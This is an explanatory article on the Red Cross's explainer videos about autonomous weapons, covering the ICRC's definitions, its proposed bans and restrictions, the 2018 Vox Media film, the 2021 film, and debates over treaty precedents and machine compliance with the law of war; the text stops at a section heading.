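# The Red Cross explainer videos on autonomous weapons

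## What the ICRC means by an autonomous weapon, and what it asks of states

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) has published a series of videos about autonomous weapons, which select targets and apply force to them without further human intervention once a person has activated them. Most of the videos run for less than three minutes. They explain to a general audience how such weapons work, why the ICRC wants people to keep control over the use of force, and which new laws it wants governments to adopt. The ICRC makes the same case at greater length in speeches and legal papers.

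The ICRC, founded in 1863 and based in Geneva, describes its mission as exclusively humanitarian: to protect and assist the victims of armed conflict. It also promotes international humanitarian law, which limits how armies may fight and protects civilians and fighters who have surrendered or are wounded. It has long helped to prepare treaties on particular weapons, and it monitors new weaponry and discusses it with governments, as it explains in *Discovering the future*. It cannot make law. In *We must decide what role we want human beings to play*, a May 2021 speech, Peter Maurer, then the ICRC's president, left the decision on new rules to states. He put the underlying question of what part people should play in life-and-death decisions in war to society as a whole.

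The ICRC's legal argument also draws on public opinion. In the paper that accompanied Maurer's speech, the ICRC (2021) counted the concerns of the public at large among the grounds for banning weapons that target people. Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, told Defense One (2021) that many states would probably take their cues from the ICRC.

### From activation to strike

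The ICRC most recently described how an autonomous weapon works in its October 2025 position paper, *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*. A person activates the weapon. Its sensors then measure something in the surroundings, such as heat, movement, shape, speed, weight or radio signals. Software compares the readings with a "target profile", a generalised description of what the weapon should hit, such as the shape or radar signature of a type of military vehicle. When the readings match the profile, the weapon strikes.

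A person decides to launch an autonomous weapon, but nobody chooses its specific target. The user probably does not know what the weapon will hit, or exactly where and when it will strike. The ICRC distinguishes autonomous weapons from all others by whether somebody chose the specific target.

A weapon can meet this test without artificial intelligence. A landmine counts as a crude autonomous weapon because the victim sets it off. A drone that only steers itself does not count, nor does a missile that locks on to a target somebody has already picked. The definition also excludes decision-support systems, which are software that advises a person who decides on an attack, though the ICRC discusses them as a separate concern in its *Frequently asked questions* on military AI.

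Many remote-controlled weapons can already find and track targets on their own, and the ICRC pointed out in 2021 that a software upgrade, or just a change of military doctrine, could remove the last human step and make them autonomous. It gave the example of "sentry guns" at certain borders, which selected human targets but needed a person to authorise each use of force. Manufacturers had already offered versions that didn't need this authorisation.

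### The military vehicle and the civilian car

The ICRC's usual example is a vehicle. In *What you need to know about autonomous weapons*, Neil Davison, the ICRC's senior scientific and policy adviser, considers a target profile that describes the shape of a military vehicle. He asks how the user can know, when activating the weapon, that a civilian car will not trigger the strike.

This example involves several different failures, and better sensors would fix only the false match, in which a car or a bus resembles a jeep or a troop carrier closely enough to fit the profile. Maurer extended the example to a weapon that strikes every bus over a wide area and that its user cannot switch off.

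A correct match can be just as bad, because a vehicle's shape does not show who is using it at the time. The ICRC notes that soldiers sometimes take over ordinary utility trucks, and that civilians flee in trucks of the same shape. A civilian vehicle that an army has requisitioned to carry troops is a lawful target only while it carries them. Even when the weapon correctly identifies a military vehicle, civilians may be standing next to it.

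These cases are hypothetical, and how persuasive they are depends on the target. The ICRC itself notes that a weapon that detects targets by the sonar signature of a type of enemy submarine is much less likely to hit a merchant ship. The cases therefore support limits on what such weapons may attack, and where, better than they support a ban on all of them. In the ICRC's reading of existing law, someone who activates a weapon against troop carriers is making an indiscriminate attack if civilian vehicles nearby could reasonably be expected to trigger it.

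### Humanitarian, legal and ethical concerns

The ICRC's humanitarian concern is that autonomous weapons will harm more people, including soldiers who have surrendered or are injured. It also fears escalation, because weapons that react very quickly to each other may leave people no time to stop them.

The ICRC's legal concern rests on the rules for attacks. Distinction requires attackers to target only combatants and military objectives, never civilians or civilian objects. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the concrete military advantage. Precautions require attackers to do everything feasible to verify their targets, keep civilian harm low and call off an attack that turns out to be unlawful. Davison told SafeGround (2021), an Australian disarmament group, that the law requires the people who carry out attacks to make specific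 judgements.

The user of an autonomous weapon must make those judgements before activating it. The ICRC holds that the attack begins at activation, though it acknowledges that lawyers disagree about this. It concludes that the user must assess in advance every strike the weapon might make, anywhere it operates and for as long as it is active. This is manageable for a few hours on an empty sea but nearly impossible in a city. It is hardest when the target is a person, because a soldier laying down a rifle to surrender and a soldier about to raise one to fire may look alike to a sensor. States do not even agree on whether a white flag means surrender or only a wish to talk.

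The ethical concern would remain even if the weapon never made a mistake. The ICRC argues that letting a machine process end a life removes human agency and moral responsibility from the act and denies the victim's dignity. It also removes the chance of mercy, since a soldier may decide not to shoot even when the law allows it. But the argument does not settle which weapons should be prohibited, and the ICRC concedes that people who share it often leave unclear whether it rules out all autonomous weapons, those that endanger people, or only those that target people directly.

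Proponents reply that autonomous weapons could be more precise than other weapons and could comply with the law better than human soldiers do. The ICRC rejects the second comparison because people use weapons in both cases. It says the proper contrast is between people who choose their targets and people who launch a weapon without choosing its targets. That seems right. The ICRC also claims that autonomy always makes compliance harder, but it bases this on reasoning about how the weapons work, not on casualty data. The argument is convincing for a weapon with a broad target profile in a crowded place, and much less so for a ship defending itself against missiles.

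### The weapons already in use

Ship defence is one of the main existing uses of autonomous weapons. Air defence systems on warships and at bases strike incoming missiles, rockets and mortar rounds. Similar "active protection" systems defend tanks. Some loitering munitions, which circle over an area until they find something to hit, have autonomous modes for attacking radars and possibly vehicles.

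Militaries have generally placed tight limits on how they use these weapons. The ICRC said in 2021 that most operated autonomously only for short periods, many were fixed in place, and almost all had a human supervisor who could intervene. They were used against typical military objects, in places without civilians or with barriers to keep civilians out. The ICRC knew of no autonomous weapons in use against people apart from landmines, which armies have used far less carefully.

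It repeated most of this description in October 2025 but added a warning about swarms, artificial intelligence in targeting and more offensive loitering munitions. By August 2026, Laurent Gisel, head of the ICRC's arms unit, was telling reporters that autonomous weapons were in use "in broader environments". Al-Monitor (2026) reported his remark and added that experts still had no confirmed case of a fully autonomous weapon directly targeting humans.

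### From agreed limits to binding rules

The ICRC first raised its concerns publicly in 2011. From 2015 it urged states to agree on international limits, but for six years it left open whether these should be treaty law, policy standards or shared good practice.

The main forum was the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty with 128 states parties according to *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026). Its members have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva since 2014. They set up a formal expert group in 2016 and adopted eleven guiding principles in 2019. The treaty suits the ICRC's purpose because states can add protocols on particular weapons, and one of these banned blinding lasers before armies had fielded them. But members decide by consensus, so a single state can hold up the rest. *Russia and the United States block legal rules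 on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) reports that the conference of November 2026 ended without a mandate to negotiate a treaty after Russia refused the word "negotiate".

On 12 May 2021 the ICRC recommended new, legally binding rules, having previously left open what form the rules should take. Maurer (2021) repeated the request in *Autonomous weapon systems raise ethical concerns for society*, a statement for the CCW's review conference that December. The ICRC asks for two bans and, for every autonomous weapon they don't cover, four types of restriction. The position paper of October 2025 has the current wording.

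| | 12 May 2021 | October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Ban: unpredictable weapons | Design or use prevents people from sufficiently understanding, predicting and explaining the effects | Design or use prevents the human user from understanding, predicting and explaining both functioning and effects |
| Ban: weapons against people | Weapons designed or used to apply force against persons | Weapons designed or used to target humans directly |
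| Restriction: types of target | Limits, such as allowing only military objectives by nature | Only military objectives by nature |
| Restriction: time, area and scale | Limits on all three | Limits on all three, including the number of strikes |
| Restriction: situations of use | Limits, such as allowing use only where civilians and civilian objects are absent | Use only where civilians and civilian objects are absent |
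| Restriction: human–machine interaction | Effective supervision, timely intervention and deactivation | The same as far as feasible; otherwise a self-destruction or self-neutralisation mechanism |

"Military objectives by nature" are things such as tanks, warships, military radars and missiles, whose military character hardly changes with circumstances. In 2021 the ICRC gave restricting targets to these objects as one example of a possible limit, and requiring that civilians be absent as another. By 2025 it treated both as rules. The newer text also adds a safeguard on supervision but loosens the requirement by accepting weapons that nobody can recall, as long as they disable themselves. Such a mechanism stops a weapon from lingering as a mine does, but it does not prevent a wrong strike before the weapon is disabled.

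The ICRC's proposed ban on targeting people would still allow an autonomous weapon to attack a crewed tank, but not a soldier walking beside it. Tanks and fighter jets are military objectives by nature, even though they usually have people inside.

Scharre predicted in 2021 that states would argue over terms such as "unpredictable". The ICRC has since partly clarified the term. It says users must be able to predict a weapon's effects "with a reasonable degree of certainty", and that weapons that incorporate machine learning, along with certain swarms, are likely to fail this test. How much certainty is reasonable remains open. Davison would ban weapons that learn their targets during use, and "perhaps" all weapons controlled by machine learning.

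The 2025 paper also argues at length that existing law already forbids much of what the ICRC wants to ban, which raises the question of why a treaty is needed. Defense One reported that the United States has pressed for compliance with the existing laws of war instead. The ICRC replies that states disagree about what those laws require of autonomous weapons, and that the laws do not settle every ethical concern. The first reason is stronger, since a rule that each government reads differently gives weapon developers little guidance. Some campaigners have wanted to ban autonomous weapons altogether. In its June 2026 advocacy paper, *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons*, the ICRC states explicitly that it does not seek this, and asks for a new CCW protocol.

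### The videos

The dates and lengths below come from the ICRC's audiovisual archive, whose dates may differ from the upload dates. The date of the 2018 film comes from *Robots Fighting Wars* (2018), on the trade site LBBOnline.

- April 2015: *A licence to kill for autonomous weapons?*, 2 min 31 s, ICRC
- 8 May 2018: *The Paradox of the Future Battlefield*, Vox Media's Explainer Studio with the ICRC
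- December 2021: *What are the dangers of autonomous weapons?*, 2 min 36 s, Nicola Eva Fell for the ICRC
- July 2022: *What are the dangers of autonomous weapons?*, short version, 21 s, Fell for the ICRC
- July 2022: *What are the dangers of autonomous weapons?*, short version, 38 s, Fell for the ICRC
- 1 November 2024: *Unpredictable autonomous weapons must be prohibited*, 28 s, the production company Genis for the ICRC
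- 1 November 2024: *Humans must make life or death decisions in war, not AI algorithms*, 12 s, Genis for the ICRC
- 12 May 2025: *Preserving human control over the use of force*, 3 min 7 s, ICRC
- 17 December 2025: *The rising threat of weaponised drones*, on a related subject, 2 min 30 s, ICRC

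## The 2018 film made with Vox Media

On 8 May 2018 the ICRC and the American publisher Vox Media released *The Paradox of the Future Battlefield*, a film about why people should keep control of autonomous weapons. Vox Media's news site, Vox, was known for "explainers", videos in which a single narrator uses graphics to explain a complicated subject. The ICRC's film uses this format, but it came from the advertising side of Vox Media.

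### An advertising studio

The Explainer Studio, which made the film, is part of Vox Creative, Vox Media's in-house advertising division. Vox Media announced the studio in October 2017 to offer its explainer format to advertisers, according to The Drum's *Vox Media is now offering up its popular explainer-style videos to brands* (2017). The first clients included Spotify and Ben & Jerry's, whose video explained the science of why people like ice cream, according to Marketing Dive. The ICRC was the first international aid organisation to work with Vox Creative. Trade reports on the film describe a partnership but do not mention whether the ICRC paid.

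Vox Media separates this work from its journalism. Armando Turco, who ran Vox Creative, said of the company's editorial staff that "they don't make Vox Creative content", in the Native Advertising Institute's *A Deeper Look Into Vox Media's Branded Content Practice* (2023). In its ethics guidelines, Vox (2018) promises to label such work clearly, for instance as "Advertiser Content". The *Ethics Statement* of The Verge, another Vox Media title, bars its reporters from producing paid content or letting a story's subjects review it before publication.

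These rules protect reporters from advertisers, but they don't make a film independent of the organisation it promotes, because the studio works under separate guidelines and exists to tell its partners' stories. In *I'm a Guy Who Makes Branded Content. We Can Make It Better*, Graham Nelson, the studio's creative director, explained the format's appeal by quoting the advertising executive David Ogilvy's advice that people read an advertisement more readily when it looks like an editorial. Nelson also wanted viewers to recognise the studio's videos immediately as branded content, but a viewer who missed the label could still mistake the ICRC's argument for a newsroom's conclusion.

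The film is therefore best understood as ICRC advocacy produced by a skilled outside studio. That doesn't make it inaccurate, and the ICRC did not hide its role.

### What the film covers

The film covers the history of arms development and makes a legal and ethical case for limiting autonomy in weapons, LBBOnline reported. It features Neil Davison of the ICRC and Peter W. Singer, a senior fellow at the think tank New America who co-wrote *Ghost Fleet*, a novel about a future world war. LBBOnline names nobody in the film who defends autonomous weapons. A companion article explained the weapons further, according to MediaPost's *Red Cross Teams With Vox Media On Weapons Awareness Campaign*. Neither outlet explains the "paradox" in the film's title.

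LBBOnline's report reads like a press release, and its wording is looser than the ICRC's own position. It describes weapons that "could one day" make life-and-death decisions without human intervention. Armed forces already used autonomous weapons in 2018 for tasks such as missile defence, so "could one day" fits only weapons that target people. The film's own wording may be more precise.

The other phrase comes from Davison, who warned that without agreed limits, responsibility for taking lives "risks being delegated to computer algorithms". A report he had prepared a month earlier is stricter, stating that responsibility always stays with people and that they cannot transfer it to a machine. It warns instead that responsibility could become so diffuse that nobody properly carries it. Davison's phrase alone could lead a viewer to conclude that a commander may blame the software, which is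 the opposite of what the ICRC believes.

### The reasoning behind it

That report, the ICRC's *Ethics and autonomous weapon systems* (2018), appeared on 3 April, five weeks before the film. It resulted from a two-day meeting in August 2017 at which the ICRC consulted philosophers, roboticists, disarmament specialists and a campaigner. The ICRC then submitted the report to the government experts who met in Geneva from 9 to 13 April, as Arms Control Today's *Ethics and Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2018) noted.

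According to the report, moral objections to a weapon have tended to come before laws against it. In 1918 the ICRC condemned poison gas as an "appalling method of waging war". It later appealed to the conscience of humanity over blinding lasers, which states banned in 1995, and denounced the carnage from anti-personnel mines before the ban of 1997. The ICRC credits such bans partly to the testimony of victims, soldiers' fears for their own side and efforts to inform the public. A film for a general audience fits that tradition. But earlier campaigners could show injuries, while much of the objection to autonomous weapons concerns how the decision to kill comes about, which is harder to show on screen.

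The central ethical argument is about intention. Someone who fires an ordinary weapon intends a specific attack, such as hitting a particular armoured vehicle on a particular street corner at that moment. The user of an autonomous weapon specifies only a target description, an area and a time period, and so forms no intention about the particular attack that follows.

If such a weapon kills a group of soldiers, an investigator can establish the cause, which is that they matched the description. But nobody can give a reason why these soldiers had to die in these circumstances, because nobody considered them. The ICRC treats giving reasons as part of moral responsibility, so it does not think holding a commander legally accountable is enough. The contrast with ordinary weapons is less sharp than it first appears, since a gunner who shells a trench may not know who is in it either, though the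 gunner does know which trench it is and when the shells will land.

Another argument concerns human dignity. Christof Heyns, a former United Nations special rapporteur on unlawful killings, argued that people become "zeros and ones" in the sights of a weapon that others programmed in advance. His objection covers soldiers whom an enemy may lawfully kill, as well as civilians.

A weapon that circles for two days is much less predictable than one that flies for ten minutes, because people and vehicles move in the meantime. Machine learning makes this worse, because if a system keeps learning after its makers test it, the tests no longer show how it will behave. The ICRC doubts that any legal review could approve such a weapon. Better engineering could reduce some of these problems, but it would not answer the argument about intention, because a weapon that reliably attacked only enemy soldiers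 would still kill people whom nobody had decided to kill.

The report also addresses supporters' argument that autonomous weapons keep a military's own soldiers out of danger. The ICRC replies that remote-controlled weapons do this too, with a possible exception for defence against missiles that arrive too fast for people to react. Supporters also claim that autonomous weapons are more precise. The ICRC answers that precision depends on how people use a weapon, and that supporters have not produced evidence for their claim.

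The cautious conclusion is that the ethical concerns, taken together, could "perhaps" rule out autonomous weapons that target people, and could limit those that target objects. In 2021 the ICRC called for a ban on autonomous weapons that target people.

### Public conscience and the polls

Ethics also enters the law through the Martens Clause, which first appeared in an 1899 treaty. Where no treaty covers a case, the clause leaves civilians and combatants under the protection of "the principles of humanity" and "the dictates of public conscience". Lawyers disagree about whether the clause is a binding test for new weapons or only ethical guidance, but either way it gives the ICRC a reason to care about public opinion.

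The ICRC cited opinion polls as a possible sign of the public conscience. In the largest, a 2017 Ipsos poll of 11,500 people in 25 countries, 56% opposed autonomous weapons and 24% supported them. In a 2011 survey, 81% of respondents rejected autonomous weapons but only 53% rejected remote-controlled drones, which suggests that autonomy itself troubles people.

Opposition in the Ipsos poll ranged from 69% in Russia to 31% in India, with the United States at 45%. Russia's government nevertheless helped block treaty negotiations in November 2026, so public opposition does not necessarily change a state's position. The ICRC warned against equating polls with public conscience, partly because respondents may have different ideas of what an autonomous weapon is. A good explainer could clarify the term, but it would also be an attempt to persuade. The ICRC would have a weak case if it later cited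 opinions shaped by its own films as independent evidence of the public conscience.

### Limits, but not yet a treaty

The film's message matched what the ICRC was asking of governments in the spring of 2018. Slim, the ICRC's head of policy, had spoken of "a real urgency" at a conference in New Delhi that January (*Conflict, Rights and the Machine*, 2018). The ICRC wanted states to set limits on autonomous weapons based on the kind and degree of human control that law and ethics require, but it was not yet asking for a treaty.

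The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of civil society groups, had been pressing governments since 2013, according to Human Rights Watch. The coalition and the ICRC drew different conclusions from the same meeting in April 2018. Wareham's *Report on Activities* (2018), written for the campaign, counted 84 participating countries and found "significant convergence" on an urgent need to negotiate new international law. The ICRC, in *Algorithmic warfare is coming. Humans must retain control*, published by the World Economic Forum, claimed only broad agreement that people must retain control over weapons. It called that "the easy part" and asked governments to settle how much control was necessary at their next meeting, in late August.

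The ICRC's narrower claim was safer because governments that rejected a treaty could still accept that people should keep control. Calling for "limits" let the ICRC appeal to those governments as well as to the campaign's allies. But the ICRC had not settled what form the limits should take, so a viewer convinced by Davison in the film would not know from his appeal what to demand.

The film came out more than three months before the August meeting. LBBOnline reported hopes that it would draw attention to autonomous weapons and other new military technology before the experts met. About 80 states were due to attend. Their diplomats worked on instructions from their capitals, so a YouTube film could reach them only indirectly, through voters, journalists or officials who saw it. States adopted their eleven guiding principles in 2019, but no evidence connects these to the film.

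### What 235,663 views can show

The film drew more than 235,663 views on YouTube in its first 24 hours, according to MediaPost, so it reached an audience well beyond the specialists who follow arms talks in Geneva. The view count is little help in judging why people watched or what they learned from it.

Some of the views may have come from paid promotion. Vox Creative distributed its clients' videos through Concert, an advertising marketplace that reached more than 200 million people, according to LBBOnline's *Vox Creative Launches The Explainer Studio*. Vox also had over three million YouTube subscribers by late 2017, as Nelson mentioned. If the film ran on that channel, which MediaPost does not specify, the first day's views equalled less than 8% of the number of subscribers. The view count does not distinguish people who looked for a film about autonomous weapons from people who saw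 it through a paid placement or a subscription feed and may not have been interested in the subject. It may also include the same person more than once.

The count also does not show how long people watched. The Drum gave two averages for the studio's earlier videos, both from Vox Media: three minutes and 20 seconds in one place and "close to five minutes" in another. The gap raises doubts about how the company measured them, and neither figure covers the ICRC's film. Even a reliable average would not show how many people watched to the end, which matters because the film's argument depends on several steps.

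It is hardest to establish whether the film changed anyone's mind. Vox Creative says on its website that good work for brands should "change a mind, change a behavior, or change the world", but view counts don't measure any of these. Surveying only viewers would not be enough either, because most respondents to the Ipsos poll opposed autonomous weapons before the film existed. A majority of the film's viewers might well oppose them whether or not it had any effect.

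A fair test would show the film to one randomly chosen group and an unrelated video to another, then ask both what an autonomous weapon is and what governments should do about it. Repeating the questions some weeks later would show whether the effect lasted. Vox Media, the studio's owner, knew how to make such comparisons. Its later sales pitch, *Your brand, your story, your world*, advertised a 20% increase in brand awareness "versus control videos". It also promised a 77% "deeper understanding of a complex issue after watching", without making clear whether 77% of viewers understood more or understanding rose by that much. Both figures are marketing claims about the company's work in general. The ICRC does not appear to have published a test of its own film, or any later viewing figure.

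## The ICRC's own film of 2021 and its short versions

The 2018 film left viewers without a clear demand to put to their governments. In its next film on the subject, *What are the dangers of autonomous weapons?*, the ICRC calls for a treaty and sets out what it should contain. The ICRC's archive dates the film to December 2021, seven months after the organisation first called for binding rules and the same month as the CCW's review conference. Nicola Eva Fell directed, edited and produced the 2-minute-36-second film for the ICRC.

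The ICRC's catalogue lists titles in English, French, Spanish and Portuguese, as well as an "international soundtrack", which normally leaves out the narration so that broadcasters can add their own. In July 2022 the ICRC added two short versions in English, of 21 and 38 seconds. The catalogue summarises each video but does not include transcripts. Its entries for the short versions spell out steps of the argument that the entry for the full film omits or compresses.

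### The argument, step by step

The film starts from the moral claim that we cannot accept a world in which an algorithm can kill and a machine "determines whether you live or die". No fact about current weapons could prove or refute this. But the wording, like Davison's phrase in 2018, is less precise than the ICRC's legal position that a human always makes the decision to attack. The film's phrase is defensible if it means only that sensor readings determine which person dies, but few viewers will draw that distinction in a film of under three minutes.

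The ICRC then claims that governments are spending "like never before" to develop drones, robots, submarines and tanks that can select and attack targets without human intervention. The catalogue entry gives no figures, but Kevin Jon Heller, a professor of international law in Copenhagen, writes in *The Concept of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (2023) that the United States spent $18 billion on research into unmanned systems between 2016 and 2020. That supports the general trend, but an unmanned system may still have a remote pilot, so the sum does not measure spending on autonomy. The political direction has since become clearer, with the US National Security Strategy of 2025 promising that America will dominate autonomous weapons, according to CIGI's *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails* (2026).

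Next comes a forecast. Many weapons that people now control remotely "may tomorrow be left to sensors and software". The entry for the 21-second version gives three examples, all of them things that "could" happen:

- Someone could program a driverless vehicle with a machine gun to "roll into cities and fire away".
- Motion, heat and video sensors could trigger an armed robot at a checkpoint.
- Large numbers of armed drones could link up and attack as a swarm.

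The checkpoint robot was closest to reality, since border sentry guns already selected human targets and needed only a person's approval to fire. The armed vehicle is the weakest example because firing at random in a city is already illegal with any weapon, while governments disagree about weapons that a commander would try to use lawfully. The swarm raises a harder problem. The ICRC explains that a complex swarm may behave in ways that its individual drones do not, so a commander could know only the probabilities of what it will do.

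"Tomorrow" was a fair word in 2021, though some writers would say that autonomous weapons were already in use. Heller states that armed forces have used weapons with a fully autonomous mode offensively in Libya, Syria and Nagorno-Karabakh, and names Russia's Lancet and Ukraine's Punisher drones as further examples. But Heller concedes in a footnote that nobody knows whether either drone has operated fully autonomously, because a person normally supervises both. In a speech at a conference organised by Austria in April 2024, the ICRC (2024) called reports of autonomous weapons in current wars "difficult to verify definitively".

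In the 38-second version, the ICRC applies the argument to cities, where it says most of today's fighting takes place. It warns that an autonomous weapon there "could easily hit a family car instead of a military vehicle". This too is a forecast, since militaries have mostly kept such weapons away from civilians, and the ICRC gives no error rate to justify "easily". But highly automated weapons have made comparable mistakes. *Algorithmic Aversion?*, a study of American public opinion, mentions several incidents in which the Patriot air defence system misidentified friendly aircraft as enemy missiles.

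The ICRC adds that harm to civilians and essential infrastructure is hard to judge in advance even when the weapon hits the right target. A strike on a legitimate target may, for example, cut the power to a hospital. This argument is the better one because it does not depend on the weapon making an error.

The last danger is speed, which the ICRC fears could cause a conflict to escalate beyond human control. The catalogue contains no example of this, so it is again a forecast, though a plausible one. But speed is also why warships need autonomous missile defences, which the ICRC would restrict but not ban.

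### Landmines, blinding lasers and cluster bombs

The ICRC concludes from these dangers that states need a new binding treaty, "just as with" anti-personnel landmines, blinding lasers and cluster bombs. Those three precedents had very different results.

The ICRC credits the 1997 landmine treaty with a vast decrease in mine victims, and blames the remaining use of mines on military powers that will not give them up before their potential enemies do. The United States, Russia and China never joined the treaty. In 2025 Finland, Poland, Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania, all neighbours of Russia, gave notice that they were leaving. The same three powers and Ukraine stayed out of the 2008 cluster munitions treaty, and Russia and Ukraine have both used cluster munitions in their war.

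The United States, Russia and China accepted the 1995 ban on blinding lasers. No army had fielded such lasers, so none had to give them up. The ICRC counts this ban and an 1868 agreement on certain exploding bullets among the most successful disarmament measures in history, because both came before the weapons reached the battlefield.

The film mentions the three treaties together, but they support the ICRC's demands to different degrees. Autonomous weapons that target people resemble blinding lasers in that, apart from mines, there is still no confirmed case of their use, so an early ban could work. But blinding lasers had limited military value, while many governments expect autonomy to help them win wars. If they continue to expect that, a treaty may well end up like the landmine ban, which has real benefits but does not include the strongest military powers.

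The history of landmine law also bears on the ICRC's proposed restrictions. In 1980 states agreed on rules for the use of mines, soon found them too weak, and in 1996 added requirements such as fencing, monitoring and limits on how long a mine could stay active. Most states still considered these rules inadequate for mines that a person sets off, and banned those mines in 1997. Anti-vehicle mines remained legal. The ICRC likewise proposes banning autonomous weapons that target people and limiting those that target objects. The precedent supports the ban but gives less support to the limits, since states had tried similar ones on anti-personnel mines and judged them inadequate.

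### Banning an object and limiting a function

A common objection to the comparison is that earlier treaties banned objects, whereas autonomy is something a weapon does. Kate Conroy, a researcher who spoke at the Red Cross and Red Crescent conference in October 2024, wrote in *Autonomous Weapons Systems* (Conroy, 2024) that these systems are "not one physical or chemical thing". An inspector can count cluster bombs in a warehouse, but a drone that waits for a person's approval may look identical to one that does not and differ only in its software.

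The contrast is real but incomplete, because the landmine treaty also bans a function. It prohibits mines that explode when a person approaches or touches them, but not mines that a soldier detonates on command. A Claymore mine can work either way, and the treaty bans it only when it is set up with a tripwire. States could therefore write a rule about how a weapon selects its targets. Checking that others obey it would be harder than with mines, because a software setting is not visible the way a tripwire is.

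Existing checks would not help much. The law requires many states to review whether new weapons are legal, but a text in the ICRC's online casebook describes these reviews as internal and dependent on good faith, with no outside inspection. An investigator could sometimes recover software or records from a weapon, but only after an attack had done harm.

The cluster munitions treaty is an awkward model for another reason. It exempts weapons with fewer than ten submunitions if each one is designed to "detect and engage a single target object" and can destroy or deactivate itself electronically. The ICRC classifies these sensor-fused munitions as autonomous weapons, so one of the treaties the film holds up as an example permits some of them, on the grounds that their sensors make them less indiscriminate than older cluster bombs. The exemption is consistent with the ICRC's wish to restrict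 some autonomous weapons and ban others, but it also shows states treating autonomy as a safeguard, a possibility the catalogue entry for the film does not mention.

### Could machines obey the law better?

In the strongest objection to the film, Heller takes this idea much further, arguing that critics compare machines with an ideal soldier who sees accurately, reasons well and controls their emotions. Real soldiers are frightened, exhausted, angry and biased, and decades of psychological research show that these conditions badly distort judgement. Heller expects that autonomous weapons will eventually obey the law better than soldiers do, as sensors and artificial intelligence improve.

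*Algorithmic Aversion?* summarises several reasons to think that they might: a machine does not have to protect itself, so it can hold fire when it is unsure of a target, and it can carry many sensors and process their readings faster than a person could. Heller argues that the harm soldiers do out of stress and anger far outweighs the benefits of their compassion. If all this is right, banning autonomous weapons that target people would lead to the deaths of some civilians.

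The ICRC basically replies that the law binds people, who must judge an attack whatever weapon they use. In its 2025 paper, the ICRC gives an example of a judgement that it believes nobody could reduce to code. A civilian who steals weapons from a military base to sell them remains protected from attack, but one who steals them to help the enemy is a lawful target during the theft. The two differ in their motives and the situation, but may look the same to a sensor. A soldier might get this wrong too, however, and Heller's argument is about whether soldiers or autonomous weapons would do so more often.

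The reply that law binds people does not help much on that question. Heller agrees that autonomous weapons do not decide anything, and thinks the people who determine what kinds of targets a weapon will attack have decided to kill. The ICRC and Heller agree that humans are responsible but disagree about whether choosing a category of target in advance is enough.

The ICRC has a better answer in the rules on precautions. These may require an army to use another weapon, where feasible, that lets a person intervene or gives civilians a warning. The alternative to an autonomous weapon could then be an operator far from danger, with the same sensors and software and the ability to refuse to fire, rather than a frightened soldier with a rifle. This would provide much of the gain in accuracy without autonomy. Heller could respond that the operator would bring back human bias, and an operator is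 no help where the enemy has jammed the communication link or a missile is seconds away. Still, advocates of autonomous weapons need to show that the weapons outperform an operator with the same technology, which is harder than showing that they outperform soldiers alone.

No one has shown that yet. Conroy considers better compliance technically possible, and points to ships' close-range defence guns, which are already highly reliable at a narrow task, but sees little investment in the controls that would make a real difference to civilians. The task is also harder in war because the enemy will try to hack, jam or deceive the weapon, and the ICRC warns that such weapons are therefore less reliable in combat than in peacetime.

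Conroy raises another difficulty for the ICRC, arguing that some of the most shocking AI-enabled harm to civilians in current wars came from attacks that people had planned meticulously and in which the software did exactly what they asked. A ban on unpredictable weapons would not have prevented those attacks.

Heller thinks critics could argue more persuasively that governments may go to war more readily if using machines puts fewer of their soldiers at risk. Better weapons would make this problem worse, because lower civilian casualties would also make war easier to accept. Heller adds that the same is true of most weapons developed in the past century. The ICRC's catalogue entries warn that fighting could escalate but do not mention that wars could become easier to start.

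### Simulation and the "Slaughterbots" films

Both short versions come with a warning that the video "contains 3D simulations and is fictionalized", according to the ICRC's catalogue. The entry for the full film has no such warning. The ICRC may have added the warning to the short versions because short clips circulate on social media without context, and viewers could mistake a simulated attack for real footage.

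Some simulation is hard to avoid, since nobody can film a weapon that does not exist yet. Bareis and Bächle (2025), in *The Realities of Autonomous Weapons*, describe the whole subject as a "hybrid space of fact and fiction". But the warning applies to the whole video, so viewers cannot tell from it that sentry guns were real, swarms were in development and the rampaging vehicle was imaginary.

The best-known fictional film about autonomous weapons is *Slaughterbots*, which the Future of Life Institute, an organisation that campaigns on the risks of technology, released with artificial intelligence experts on 13 November 2017. Common Dreams (2017) reported that the release coincided with the first formal UN talks on limiting such weapons, and that the film shows small drones killing lawmakers and student activists. The drones carry cameras, facial recognition software and explosives. Peter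 Lee, a specialist in politics and ethics at the University of Portsmouth, accused the filmmakers of trying to frighten viewers into action. In *Should we fear the rise of drone assassins?*, he compared the effect to the panic over the science fiction of H. G. Wells.

A sequel, *Slaughterbots – if human: kill()*, appeared at almost the same time as the ICRC's film. The campaign's website, *The urgent fight to stop Slaughterbots*, dates it to 30 November 2021, although the institute's newsletter announced it as new on 13 December. According to Jones (2021), in *Special Newsletter*, the sequel's "vision for action" follows the ICRC's recommendations, especially the ban on weapons that target people. The newsletter also announced that Maya Brehm of the ICRC would join a panel discussion about the sequel.

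The two organisations thus promoted overlapping laws with different kinds of film. *Slaughterbots* and its sequel tell stories, while the ICRC's film makes an argument and illustrates it with simulation. Jones also made a stronger claim than the ICRC, writing that "slaughterbots have been used on the battlefield". This went well beyond the evidence, since the ICRC still could not verify such reports more than two years later. The ICRC's "may tomorrow" was more accurate, but by appearing on a panel about the sequel, it would have risked making the stronger claim seem more credible.

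The short versions have a different weakness. Their entries give only one of the three legal demands listed in the full film's entry, that "unpredictable" autonomous weapons should be prohibited. That demand does not fit the examples well. The checkpoint robot is objectionable mainly because it targets people, which the ICRC proposes to ban separately. A robot that reliably shot everyone who approached would be quite predictable in the everyday sense. The danger to the family car is a reason to keep autonomous weapons out of cities, which falls under the ICRC's proposed restrictions. Someone who saw only a short version could reasonably conclude that the ICRC would accept these weapons once they were dependable.

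### Does fiction change opinions?

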